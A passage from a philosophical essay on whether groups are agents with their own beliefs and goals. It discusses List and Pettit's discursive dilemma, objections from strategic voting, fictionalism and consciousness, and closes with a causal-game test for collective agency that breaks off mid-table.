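Roth finds it awkward that List and Pettit rely on Dennett to defend realism, because he reads Dennett as an instrumentalist who treats beliefs and desires as tools for prediction. Realists can reply that the predictions succeed because there is a pattern in the behaviour. The airline would cut its fares in response to rivals even if no economist had studied it, and someone who considered only its employees one at a time might never notice this pattern. But Dennett's informal test does not specify how much predictive success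 agency requires.

Behaviour may also provide too little evidence. Strohmaier (2020) argues that functionalism can deal with certain cases of coinciding groups that interpretationism cannot. For example, the same five people might serve as both the housing board and the parks board of a small town. Someone watching them may be unable to tell which board holds which belief, but a functionalist can ask which board's procedure produced it. List and Pettit also accept functionalism, so they can use Dennett's test as evidence of agency without claiming that passing it is all there is to being an agent.

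### Members who vote strategically

Moen argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021) that we usually understand a group better by looking at its members, because they are agents themselves and know how their votes will affect the result. A member votes strategically if she misreports her opinion on one question to get the answer she wants on another. The discursive dilemma arises only if enough members vote sincerely.

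In the pay case, two of the three workers accept each premise. Worker A thinks the danger is serious, but she opposes giving up the pay rise because she thinks the device won't work. If she votes that the danger is not serious, that premise fails by two votes to one and the company rejects the sacrifice. All three workers get the outcome they want, but the company has now recorded a judgment about the danger that A and C both think is false.

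Any worker, not only A, can defeat the sacrifice by voting against either of the premises he or she accepts, because each premise passes by a single vote. If B did so by voting that the device was ineffective, the company would instead record that the danger was serious and the device ineffective. Workers who did not know how their colleagues would vote might reject every premise to be safe. If they all did this, the company would reject all three premises, although two of the three workers believe each one.

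Moen concludes that the procedure doesn't affect the result when members care most about the outcome. The company rejects the sacrifice whether it votes on the premises or directly on the conclusion. The workers' preferences explain the result, so describing the company as reasoning from its own premises would miss that explanation.

Moen argues that the procedure also makes no difference when members care most about the reasons. Suppose a university committee will grant tenure only to someone good at both research and teaching. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another thinks she is good only at research, and the third only at teaching. If they vote directly on tenure, Moen expects the last two to vote yes, against their own opinion, to make the committee accept their views about her strengths.

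This is less convincing. To grant tenure, the committee has to hold that the candidate is good at both research and teaching. A member who thinks only her research is good then sees the committee accept one of his judgments and reject the other. If the committee refuses tenure because of her teaching alone, it accepts both his judgments, but if it refuses because of her research alone, it rejects both. He therefore has no clear reason to lie. Still, Moen's objection requires only that some members care about the outcome, and many do.

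Strategic voting can also make a group's beliefs diverge from the facts. Moen imagines a political party that will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three premises: emissions cause global warming, cuts will not harm the economy, and cuts will not intolerably restrict liberty. All three of its members believe that emissions cause global warming, but two oppose the cuts, one because of the economy and the other because of liberty. Those two vote against all three premises to make sure that the policy fails. The party therefore denies that emissions cause global warming, although every member believes it.

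An observer who treated the party as a rational agent would have expected it to accept something so obvious. According to Moen, we can understand its denial only by looking at why the members voted as they did, which amounts to taking the physical stance towards the party. He accepts that explanations at different levels can complement each other and that the intentional stance sometimes works for groups, but he argues that it works less reliably for them than for individuals, who are not made of smaller agents with plans of their own.

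### Can groups make honesty worthwhile?

List and Pettit knew about this problem. They answer that a well-designed group makes honesty "incentive compatible", meaning that no member can get a result she prefers by misreporting her opinion. As Moen notes, Franz Dietrich and List proved that only a dictatorship can guarantee this for all possible preferences when the propositions are connected and the voting rule always gives complete and consistent judgments and responds to votes in a minimally sensible way. The group therefore has to take account of what its members care about.

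The company could choose a procedure that suits its workers' concerns. If they care only about the sacrifice, they can vote on it directly and have no reason to lie. Moen replies that this does not support realism, and he is right about the pay case, since the company then simply adopts its workers' unanimous opinion.

Alternatively, the group could change what its members care about. List and Pettit suggest an ethos in which people think well of colleagues who vote honestly and badly of those who don't. If it worked, the procedure would again determine the company's judgment. But members could recognise a dishonest vote only if they knew one another's real opinions, and Moen doubts they would disapprove of one that gave most of them what they wanted. List and Pettit admit that it is hard to see how to create such an ethos. This is a problem for them because they say their theory should work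 for "real people, who behave strategically when this is expedient".

The pay case makes strategic voting look easier than it often is, because a single vote decides each premise. Suppose there were 300 workers, 100 with A's opinions, 100 with B's and 100 with C's. Each premise would have 200 supporters, and 50 of them would have to misreport their opinion of it before it lost its majority. A worker acting alone could not change the result, so she would have little reason to lie, although a union or faction could still organise 50 workers to do so.

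Strategic voting also requires members to know which conclusion their votes will support. Members of Pettit's party cannot easily vote in March with September's spending decision in mind. A large organisation may collect its premises from engineers, lawyers and accountants who never find out what it will infer from them. These specialists may report their views sincerely only because they cannot tell how misreporting them would help.

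Members' misreporting of their opinions does not show that the group has no beliefs. Suppose that, after A's dishonest vote, the company cancels its electrical inspections and tells its insurer that the site is safe. Its recorded judgment about the danger then guides what it does, so on a functionalist account that judgment is a belief, even though two of the workers think it is false. If the company instead continues the inspections, the record was just a pretext for refusing the device. The party in Moen's example might similarly campaign against climate science for years because of a vote that no member meant sincerely. It would then be acting on a judgment that all its members reject, a possibility that Quinton denied.

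Moen could reply that we still need to look at the members to explain how the party came to hold such a belief. But we also need to look at someone's eyes to explain why he confuses red and green, and he is still an agent. Errors of this kind would count against a group's agency if they were so common that treating the group as an agent rarely gave good predictions. Moen's examples are invented, so they show how strategic voting can produce errors but not how often it does. His argument limits realism without defeating it. A group's rules may prescribe a premise-based procedure, but to infer that the group has judgments of its own, we also have to know how its members use the rules and whether the group acts on the results.

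### Group agents as useful fictions

Someone might accept that we need to talk as if groups were agents and still deny that they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of saying that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates should remain low. A fictionalist thinks such a statement is useful but, strictly speaking, false. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin held that a group is a subject only by a fiction we use to keep discussion short. Quinton's view that such talk is metaphorical belongs to the same tradition.

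This challenges (2), because false descriptions can be indispensable in science too. Engineers could hardly design a bridge by calculating what each atom in a steel beam will do, so they treat the beam as a continuous solid, without inferring that it really is continuous.

List's argument is compatible with this, since it justifies a description only provisionally, and here we have a special reason to reject the description. Something made of separate atoms can't be continuous. The fictionalist needs a similar reason for groups. It isn't enough to point out that a company consists of people, since being made of people is not obviously incompatible with having beliefs and goals.

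In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) rejects three views on which group agents are fictions. On the expressive view, which Austin and Quinton held, talk of group agents is metaphorical. Pettit's account of agency suggests why this view is inadequate. If an airline wants to keep its passengers and lower fares don't work, we expect it to try something else, such as a loyalty scheme, whereas we don't expect an "angry" sea to look for another way to sink a ship that survived the first storm. Austin also thought that group talk saves words, but then there must be a longer statement that it abbreviates. In the pay case, that statement can't be that the workers think the sacrifice is justified, because none of them does. It would have to describe their votes on the premises and what they do with the result, and a realist could take that as a description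 of how the company believes something.

A group agent is a "pragmatic" fiction if the agency we ascribe to it belongs to some individual or set of individuals. This is often true. When a firm simply does what its owner decides, its intentions are hers. But List and Pettit deny that it is always true, since the discursive dilemma shows that even a majority may have no consistent view for the group to adopt. In the pay case, the chairperson only counts hands, and no worker or subset of workers holds the whole set of judgments the company acts on.

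Pettit's remaining category is the "theoretical" fiction, a group agent that we could leave out of our theories of society without loss. Moen defends the eliminativist position that group agents are fictions of this kind. Whether that position holds depends on how well we can explain what groups do in terms of their members.

The encyclopedia also mentions a reply to fictionalism based on responsibility. People sue tobacco companies for their actions, which seems to presuppose that the companies had intentions. This reply is weak by itself, because a court may treat a company as a person to make it easier to compensate the victims, and fictionalists already accept that the fiction is useful.

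### Explaining groups through individuals

In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) argues that the science of human cooperation does not need group agents. She relies on the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares the behaviour of chimpanzees and young children to explain how human morality evolved.

When chimpanzees hunt monkeys together, they may look like a team. On Tomasello's interpretation, each one is trying to catch the monkey for itself and adjusts its movements to those of the others. After the kill, each tries to take all the meat, and the strongest usually gets the most. Spiegel compares them to people who run to the same shelter in a storm without having a common aim. Human beings can cooperate more closely, and Tomasello thinks that this ability developed in two steps:

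- About two million years ago, early humans had to hunt together or starve. Partners learned to form a joint goal, such as catching a particular antelope, and to understand both their own role and the other's.
- About 150,000 years ago, groups became too large for everyone to know everyone else. People learned to rely on conventions that all members of their culture knew, and knew that the others knew, so that strangers could cooperate without first agreeing on what to do.

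Tomasello sometimes refers to the partners as a "we" or a plural agent. Spiegel reads this as shorthand for individuals who have synchronised their intentions, and she thinks we can describe larger groups in the same way, using only individuals and their properties. The members contribute their individual intentions, some rule combines these into a common one, and everyone assents to the result, at least implicitly.

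List and Pettit say that treating a group as a single agent can make explanations simpler. Spiegel replies that simplicity is a practical advantage but isn't evidence that something exists. She compares talk of group agents to thermodynamics, which describes a gas by its overall properties. This is much simpler than describing every particle, but physicists can still derive the laws of thermodynamics from statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of particles behave. She expects research to describe what groups do in terms of individuals in ever greater detail.

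The comparison supports her view less than she thinks. Physicists explained temperature by the motion of particles but did not conclude that gases have no temperature. Similarly, if we could explain everything a company does by describing its members, we might conclude that we had found out what its beliefs consist in. Such an explanation would undermine the claim that we need group agency to explain what companies do, but it would not show that group agents are unreal.

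Tomasello's work also explains something different from what List and Pettit's does. The antelope hunters are much like the bathers who form a human chain, and List agrees that such people act jointly without forming another agent. A theory of how humans became able to cooperate does not establish whether a court or a company with settled procedures is an agent. In the pay case, all the workers may assent to the result, as Spiegel's account requires, but none of them thinks it is right. We still have to decide whether to call the result the company's judgment.

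Spiegel holds that we should assume the existence of whatever our best empirical theories describe, which is close to List's (2). They disagree about which theories are best. She considers Tomasello's hypothesis one of the best theories of collective life, whereas List points to the economics of the firm and to international relations. If her prediction about future research turns out to be right, it will weaken (1), but the prediction is not yet a reason to reject the explanations economists already have.

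Her criticism of arguments from responsibility is stronger. List and Pettit think that blaming the group, as well as the individuals who made the decisions, gives other members a reason to keep their leaders in check. In 2019, for example, the US consumer protection authority fined Facebook about five billion dollars for privacy violations, above all in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company had collected the data of around 87 million users. Spiegel objects that such a fine may fall on an employee who loses his job or an investor who loses her money, though neither knew about the violations. Whether she is right depends on how companies pass on their losses. Either way, the usefulness of fining a company is weak evidence that the company is an agent, because it shows only that fines influence people.

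### Whether attitudes require consciousness

Some people will reject group agency whatever social scientists say, because they think only a conscious being can really believe or want something. Roth mentions John Searle's view that only individual brains can have states that are about anything. Others have argued against functionalism on the grounds that group minds are implausible.

Functionalists reply that having a belief is different from having an experience. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, although she isn't thinking about Paris. Her belief consists in how she would answer questions, plan journeys and draw conclusions. A critic can say that it counts as a belief only because she could wake up and consciously think of it. But the company can also recall what it has decided, for instance when the secretary reads out the minutes and a member points out a contradiction.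 If the critic insists that somebody must experience something *as the company*, the functionalist will ask what this experience would add to the explanation of what the company does.

We therefore need to separate two senses of "conscious". According to Moen, both List and Pettit have argued that group agents are conscious in the sense that they must be aware of their own attitudes to keep them consistent. A group that takes a straw vote and repairs a contradiction shows this kind of awareness. The other sense is phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be the thing in question, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache.

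List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues that group agents lack phenomenal consciousness. He relies on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system integrates information across its parts. The sensors in a digital camera respond to light independently, so the camera as a whole registers little more than they do separately, whereas the regions of a waking brain constantly affect one another. A company's members exchange information through meetings, telephone calls and memos, but these connect the members far more loosely than the parts of any one member's brain are connected.

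List was responding to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who had argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel reasoned that if consciousness depends only on how matter is organised, it is hard to name a relevant feature that brains have and a large, responsive country lacks. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues, in reply to List, that groups could in principle integrate information in the way consciousness may require, though their experience would probably be very different from ours.

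Pettit seems to take a position in between. In *Consciousness Incorporated*, he asks whether a group acquires a new, collective sort of consciousness by becoming an agent. In the blog post *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel reads Pettit as accepting a mild form of collective consciousness that is philosophically interesting but not very mysterious. Schwitzgebel finds it unclear whether this form includes any stream of experience.

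List's conclusion depends on a theory of consciousness that many scientists dispute, and nobody knows how to check whether a country feels anything. But his claim that groups are agents does not depend on whether they are conscious. He can consistently say that a company has beliefs and goals but no conscious experience. These claims conflict only if having beliefs and goals requires experience, and anyone who thinks it does has already rejected the functionalist account of agency on which List and Pettit rely.

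### What Pettit concedes

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit grants that group agents, unlike individual people, are not centres of perception, memory or sentience. A company learns of a flood in its warehouse because a caretaker sees the water and reports it. List and Pettit call members the group's "eyes and ears", but the caretaker does the seeing. The company can respond to the flood and prepare for the next one without feeling any distress.

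Pettit also concedes that a group may have no degrees of belief or desire. It typically just accepts or rejects a proposition. This can lead it into mistakes that a person might avoid, such as accepting the pay sacrifice when every worker is only fairly confident of each premise. Pettit may be conceding more than he needs to, because some organisations do use probabilities. A central bank, for example, can estimate the risk of a recession, publish the estimate and set interest rates accordingly. But a group needs a special procedure to do this, whereas people have stronger and weaker convictions without trying.

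Finally, Pettit limits group minds to a narrow range of topics. Roth quotes him as claiming only that a group will be rational "within relevant domains". A bakery may have judgments about flour prices and a rival's new shop, but it has none about the moons of Jupiter, even if all the bakers are keen astronomers. It can still be an agent, since the robot that stands bottles upright has an even narrower range and meets List and Pettit's three conditions. For Pettit, the purpose that a group exists to advance determines which topics are relevant to it. But the dilemmas he uses to show that groups have minds of their own mostly concern judgments, and they do not explain how a group could have a purpose that its members lack.

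## From a group's judgments to a group's goals

An agent should revise its judgments when they don't match the world, but when the world doesn't match its goals, it should try to change the world. The company in the pay case judges that the sacrifice is justified. It could record this in the minutes and do nothing more, just as a person can stay on the sofa while judging that she ought to exercise. To have an intention, the company must also be set to give up the pay rise and buy the device. To have a goal, it must keep pursuing some outcome, such as a workplace where nobody gets electrocuted, even when its first attempt fails. The discursive dilemma by itself provides only the judgment.

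### The chairperson's announcement

Pettit thinks the argument extends naturally from judgment to intention. Once all three premises have passed, the procedure entitles the chairperson to tell the workers that "our intention is fixed". Because the company follows its procedure, it is firmly disposed to give up the pay rise, and Pettit counts this disposition as an intention. The workers form their own intentions only after the announcement and because of it, so he concludes that the company's intention cannot consist of theirs.

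A sceptic could reply that the chairperson only announced a result, and that nobody intended anything until the workers took it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* raises a worry close to Ludwig's point about conditional intentions. If each worker already intends to keep the company consistent, the gap between the company and its workers may come only from describing the case too narrowly. Roth, who makes the same objection, accepts that the workers' standing intentions may differ in content from the company's, but he thinks they make the gap much smaller.

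The difference in content still matters. A footballer who intends to accept the referee's decisions does not intend the referee to award a penalty against her team. Similarly, a worker can intend to abide by the result of the votes without intending the sacrifice. But the objection is right that the worker's standing intention, together with the announcement, explains what she does. This explanation could show what the company's intention consists in without showing that the company has no intention, just as explaining the temperature of a gas does not show that the gas has no temperature.

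The pay case is nevertheless weaker evidence about intentions than about judgments. Worker A can think for years that the device doesn't work, so the gap between her judgment and the company's can last. The gap between the workers' intentions and the company's probably closes within minutes, because the company can buy the device only if some of its workers intend to carry out the steps required. The gap could last longer in a large organisation, where a payroll clerk who leaves the rise out of the wages and a buyer who orders electrical equipment may each intend only their own task.

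### Does the decision settle anything?

Ordinary intentions settle questions, and Roth tests whether the company's supposed intention does the same. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday may still wonder on Saturday which path to take, but she does not normally wonder whether to go unless something has changed, such as if she has broken a leg. If she regularly reopened the question for no reason, we would doubt that she had intended to go.

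Suppose a group has decided to do something and only one member, Andre, can carry it out. Pettit holds that individuals have priority over the groups they belong to, so Andre has to decide whether to act for the group or for himself. Pettit calls the idea that a group could simply take over a member's mind "clearly crazy" and compares it to demonic possession. But Roth argues that if Andre still has to decide, the question of what to do is still open, and the group has not really formed an intention.

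Roth argues that the group can't simply rely on someone else stepping in if Andre refuses, because often nobody else is available, and somebody would have to find the substitute on the group's behalf, which raises the same problem again. He also argues that it isn't enough for the group to reasonably predict that someone will act, because intending involves more than predicting. When an attempt to do what they intend goes wrong, people try something else, rather than merely revising a prediction. In his example, a department wants its head to reconsider a hiring decision and picks a member to tell her, but the member forgets. This looks like a failure to follow through, not just a mistaken prediction.

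Roth proposes that members act directly on the group's intention. Someone who decided yesterday to go shopping after work goes without deciding again. A member could likewise treat the group's decision as having settled what she will do. This requires the group to have an authority over her like that of her own past decisions. Roth only sketches this idea, and says he is not yet convinced that groups have minds.

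Pettit can accept most of this. Andre can be free to refuse without deliberating every time, just as the cyclist can be free to stay at home on Saturday without reopening her question. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit also explains how a group can make a decision hold. A person who does not act on an attitude she has reported can usually excuse herself by saying that she misread her mind or changed it. A group that announces an intention cannot say that it misread its mind, because the announcement creates the intention. If it pledges to act, it also gives up the excuse that it changed its mind, and it has a reason to keep its word because it gains from other people's trust. The company makes such a pledge when it signs a contract for the device. Pettit thinks groups can pledge only intentions, because their beliefs have to respond to evidence and their desires to what is attractive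 about the things desired, and groups control neither the evidence nor what makes those things attractive.

The forgetful department suggests a way to tell a group's intention from a decision that members merely adopt. Suppose the department reviews its list of tasks at the next meeting, notices that nobody has spoken to the head, and gives the job to someone else. Through its own procedure, it has made the adjustment that Roth expects of anyone who intends something. If everything depended on one member's memory, the group would have made a decision but would have no means of following it through. Pettit's account of the pay case ends at the announcement, so it doesn't show whether the company has such a means.

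### Goals, accidents and policies

A group's actions often have results that are nobody's goal. Thousands of drivers set out at eight because they want to be at work by nine, and together they cause a traffic jam. None of them wants the jam, and it isn't a goal of the drivers as a group either, because if half the offices let their staff work from home, nothing would bring other cars onto the road to restore it.

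The jam may come back after the city builds an extra lane, since the faster road attracts more drivers. It comes back in only one way, through individual drivers who take the road because it seems quicker, though this looks a little like persistence. When the jam clears, neither the individual drivers nor the group looks for another way to cause one. The drivers therefore lack purposive flexibility with respect to the jam.

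A fixed policy is hard to tell from a goal because it may serve the same outcome for years. Suppose a library requires staff to order a new copy of any book that has been missing for twelve months. This rule keeps the collection complete as long as the books stay in print. If a missing book goes out of print and the staff give up when the publisher can't supply it, the library was following a policy. If they try second-hand dealers and then ask another library for a scan, the library has the goal of keeping its collection complete.

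The same test applies to the company. Suppose the safety device is sold out. If the company drops the matter, it had only a plan to buy a device. If it looks for another supplier or has an electrician rewire the building, it has a goal that the device was meant to serve.

### Three ways to lack a group's goal

The claim that a group has a goal its members lack can mean that no member ranks the possible outcomes as the group does, that no member has ever considered the goal, or that every member rejects it.

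The claim about rankings is the easiest to support. Suppose a group of two people chooses whichever of three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, has the highest total value.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Equal-weight sum | 10 | 10 | 14 |

The group chooses *c*, although Member 1 ranks *a* first and Member 2 ranks *b* first. Neither member shares the group's ranking, which puts *c* first and ties *a* and *b* for second.

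But this is just a compromise. Each member values *c* at 7, whereas tossing a coin between *a* and *b* would give each an average of only ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Both therefore have good reason to accept *c*, and once they do, each will probably intend it. Choosing by the sum also means the group will never pick an option when both members prefer another, because the one they both value more has a higher total.

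The group's choice also depends on how much weight each member gets. If Member 1's values have weight *w* and Member 2's have weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

*a*: 10*w*,  *b*: 10(1 − *w*),  *c*: 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7.

Option *c* wins only if *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7. Tripling all of Member 1's numbers has the same effect as setting *w* to 0.75, and then *a* wins. So before we can say what the group wants, we need a reason to think that 10 means the same for both members. Even then, the sum is only an aggregate attitude unless the group acts on it.

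In large organisations, many members have never considered the group's goals. Pettit allows that most of them endorse decisions only by not using their power to object or leave. Cases where nobody has considered a goal are much rarer but seem possible. For example, a foundation might follow detailed instructions that its founders, now dead, wrote for keeping a river fit for salmon. One clerk buys water rights, another pays farmers not to spray their fields, and a third tests the water and moves money between the other two budgets as the readings change. Each knows that the work serves the foundation, which is enough for acquiescence, but none has ever asked what the work is meant to achieve.

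The foundation keeps the river clean by different means as conditions change, so it has some purposive flexibility. The clerks have no wishes about the river, so the foundation's goal is not a compromise between their wishes. But they might be delighted with the goal if somebody explained it to them. The case therefore shows that a group can have a goal its members lack, but not that the goal can conflict with what they want.

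The pay case involves such a conflict. All three workers think the company should keep the pay rise, yet it sets out to spend the money on the device. If each worker values keeping the rise more than buying the device, adding up their values could not produce this result. The conflict arises because the company derives its answer from other answers without asking the workers what they think of the result. Of the ways members can lack a group's goal, only this one contradicts Quinton as the dilemma about judgments does.

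### Means and final ends

Even in the pay case, the workers may reject only a means (something wanted because it leads to something else) and not a final end (something wanted for its own sake). All three presumably want to be both safe and well paid. They disagree with the company only about whether this device is worth the money.

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit starts from people who already have a common purpose and asks how they can keep their judgments about pursuing it consistent. He deliberately doesn't explain what sharing a purpose involves, but he expects that the members' joint intentions could explain it, along lines developed by the philosopher Michael Bratman. If this is right, every member has the group's purpose, and the dilemma can only give the group new means of achieving it.

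The founding of a group supports the same conclusion. Whatever the answer to Townsend's puzzle about how group agents first form, a group cannot choose its original ends through procedures it does not yet have. Those ends must therefore come from its founders or from an outsider, such as the legislature that sets up a court.

A group can keep a goal after everyone who held it has gone. For example, a foundation can have looking after a river as a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake, even if no current member has that final goal. The clerks who do the work only need to go along with it. However, someone did once give the foundation that goal.

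Whether a group can acquire a *new* final end in this way is less clear. Pettit writes that a group's goals may be "fixed or fluid", and that an agent may rely on procedures to identify its goals. A possible example is a heritage society whose members all agree that a building is worth preserving for its own sake if and only if it is beautiful, historically important and loved by local people. Three members vote on an old chapel, and each thinks it fails a different one of these criteria. As in the pay case, every premise passes by two votes to one. The society concludes that the chapel is worth preserving for its own sake, which none of its members believes, and sets about preserving it.

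The society is saving the chapel as an end in itself, but that end is not entirely new. The members already shared the general end of preserving buildings that meet the criteria, and the society has only added the judgment, which the members reject, that the chapel meets them. The dilemma can therefore give a group new applications of its ends as well as new means to them.

A means could also turn into an end. Suppose the society starts an annual fair to pay for the chapel's roof. By the time the roof is finished, the fair has a committee, a budget and a rule that each organiser must find a successor. The society moves the fair indoors when it rains and borrows money when sales are poor. Every member privately finds it a chore and helps only because it is her turn. The fair no longer serves any other goal, yet the society keeps adapting to hold it. On a functionalist account, the fair looks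 like a final end that nobody gave the society. A critic could call it a habit, and whether the critic is right depends on how much else the society would change to keep the fair going.

Such cases are probably rare, since someone usually comes to enjoy the fair or to value being its organiser. So if functionalism is right, the idea that a group can acquire a final end that no member holds is coherent, but it doesn't follow from the discursive dilemma. Neither the workers nor Pettit's political party is an example.

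### Authorised and constructed voices

Who or what speaks for a group affects how easily it comes to have attitudes that no member holds. Pettit begins with a simple arrangement from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The members of a company of merchants authorise one spokesperson, who decides the company's purposes and beliefs, updates them when necessary and gives the members their tasks. She may direct everything herself, or let routines run and step in only when there is a problem.

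When the spokesperson says on the company's behalf that it wants to open a route to India, her statement makes this true, because the members have agreed to act on what she says. A journalist who said the same thing would only be reporting what the company wants, and could be wrong. Pettit sees no mystery in the spokesperson's authority, since it comes from the members' acquiescence.

Under this arrangement, most of the merchants may lack the company's goals, but the spokesperson will normally hold them. Pettit himself remarks that we could describe the case as one powerful individual getting others to carry out her wishes. Her mind and the company's can differ, since her words count even if she does not mean them. She might announce the route to India only to honour her predecessor's promise, while privately hoping that it fails. But this takes insincerity or a sense of duty, and she would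 still intend the voyage as a means to keeping the promise.

Hobbes thought that a majority vote could take the spokesperson's place. Pettit calls both the spokesperson and the majority ready-made voices, because the group adopts a will or a set of votes that exists independently of it. Majority voting never commits the group to a view that most members reject, but the discursive dilemma shows that it may commit the group to contradictory views. So the group has to construct a voice by starting from members' votes and correcting them to make them consistent.

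A group can keep its judgments consistent by taking straw votes, by having a committee check the results, or by having a committee list the consistent combinations for members to choose from. For *p*, *q* and their conjunction, there are four consistent combinations: accept both *p* and *q*, accept only *p*, accept only *q*, or accept neither. When majorities support *p*, *q* and the denial of *p* ∧ *q*, each of these combinations requires the group to endorse at least one thing that most of its members reject.

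The group need not endorse anything that all its members reject. In Pettit's example with three members, one accepts both propositions, one accepts only *p* and one accepts only *q*, so three of the four possible combinations match somebody's opinions exactly. The fourth, which accepts neither proposition, matches nobody's, but each judgment in it has at least one supporter. For the group to reach a conclusion that no member supports, the members' judgments must form a pattern like the one in the pay case. A constructed voice makes such a conclusion possible even when everyone is sincere, but it does not make it likely.

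Construction can also fail. Pettit accepts that members may refuse to give way, and that the group might then have to dissolve.

A voice, whether authorised or constructed, gives a group a goal only if the members act on it. A company can announce that its purpose is to improve its customers' health, and then withdraw its healthiest products whenever profits fall. Pettit allows that a group also has attitudes its voice does not express, which we ascribe to make sense of what the group does. To find out what this company wants, we would have to see whether it keeps pursuing health or profit when it cannot have both.

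## A formal test for the goals of a composite

One way to find out whether a company wants health or profit is to change its circumstances and see what it does. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn this idea into a mathematical test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. The test applies to composites, systems made of two or more components that are, or may be, agents themselves. It compares two models of the same composite. The detailed model contains every component and what each one is trying to do. The simpler model represents the components as a single agent with a single goal. The composite counts as an agent with that goal if the simpler model correctly predicts what happens when someone interferes with the components.

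Imagine a diner who doesn't care how his dinner tastes, as long as he eats the highest-rated dish. The food critic who writes the ratings doesn't care what he eats, as long as her ratings are accurate. If the restaurant hires a worse fish cook, she lowers the rating of the fish and he switches to the lamb. Someone who had never heard of the ratings could predict the switch by treating the pair as one person who wants the best-tasting dinner, although neither of them wants that. The same method would keep working if the fish improved again or the whole menu changed.

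Like the interpretationist test, this one depends only on behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that it captures everything philosophers mean by agency.

### Agents and best responses

The test builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts something as an agent, roughly, if it would behave differently once it knew that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does so perfectly, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

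In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,
left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30,

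so it goes right. If someone swaps the two probabilities for the cheese and the mouse learns of this, its chances swap too, and it goes left.

This is a small causal game, a kind of model that Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) to combine game theory with the study of cause and effect. A causal game has variables for decisions (the mouse's direction), chance events (where the mouse ends up) and how well each agent does (whether it gets the cheese). In a "mechanised" game, each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. The slipperiness of the ice is part of the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the mouse's way of choosing is the mechanism for its direction. The interventions that matter here change a mechanism and let the agents adjust.

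Let *U* be a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and let *c* be an agent's context, meaning every mechanism except the agent's own decision rule. A rule π is a best response to *c* if no other rule does better on average:

E[*U* | π, *c*] ≥ E[*U* | π′, *c*] for every available rule π′.

Jørgensen and colleagues call something an agent with goal *U* if it plays a best response in every context. It is a non-trivial agent if the way it reacts to what it observes also differs between at least two contexts. The mouse is non-trivial because it changes direction when the cheese moves.

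### Two routes to one prediction

A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model that is faithful to a more detailed one. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) gives an early definition, and *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the idea with an election. The 99 voters are in three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. Members of the same group are equally likely to vote yes after seeing the same advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every vote, while the simpler one has only each group's total and the winner.

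Suppose the campaign runs the first advertisement. The modeller can predict the result by working out how the 99 people will vote and adding up the votes in each group, or by running the advertisement in the simpler model and reading off the totals. The simpler model is faithful if both methods give the same probabilities, whichever advertisements the campaign runs. Some interventions, such as forcing the third voter to vote yes, have no clear counterpart in the simpler model, so the modeller also has to specify which ones to translate.

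Jørgensen and colleagues apply the same idea to models with agents. Let *L*(*y*) be the outcomes that the detailed model predicts after an intervention *y*, once every agent has adjusted to the others. More exactly, it is a set of probability distributions, because agents can sometimes settle in more than one way. Let *H*(*z*) be the same for the simpler model after an intervention *z*. Two translations connect the models, τ for outcomes and ω for interventions. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

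τ(*L*(*y*)) = *H*(ω(*y*))

for every intervention *y* that ω covers, including the one that changes nothing. In words, changing the parts, letting them settle and then summarising the result must lead to the same prediction as making the corresponding change in the simpler model and letting its single agent respond. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every possible setting of the simpler model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the parts.

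### A learner made of an actor and a critic

The diner and the food critic resemble the two parts of an actor-critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and minimises the squared difference between that estimate and the reward that follows. The actor maximises predicted reward by choosing the action with the highest estimate.

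Kenton and colleagues discuss this design to address a puzzle they credit to Christiano, who questioned an established method for inferring from a diagram what a system has an incentive to influence. If we draw the critic as the only agent, which seems reasonable at first, the method wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that the correct diagram has two agents, and that a coarser diagram with one agent is also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues give an argument for the coarser diagram.

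Their model has two actions, 0 and 1, and two states of the world, also 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability *s*₀, and action 1 does so with probability *s*₁. The learner receives a reward with probability *r*₀ in state 0 and *r*₁ in state 1. An accurate critic's estimate for action *a* is

*Q*(*a*) = (1 − *s*ₐ)*r*₀ + *s*ₐ*r*₁,

and the actor chooses action 1 if *Q*(1) is at least as high as *Q*(0). Suppose that *s*₀ = 0.3 and *s*₁ = 0.8, and that someone then swaps the rewards for the two states.

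| | *r*₀ | *r*₁ | *Q*(0) | *Q*(1) | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1 |
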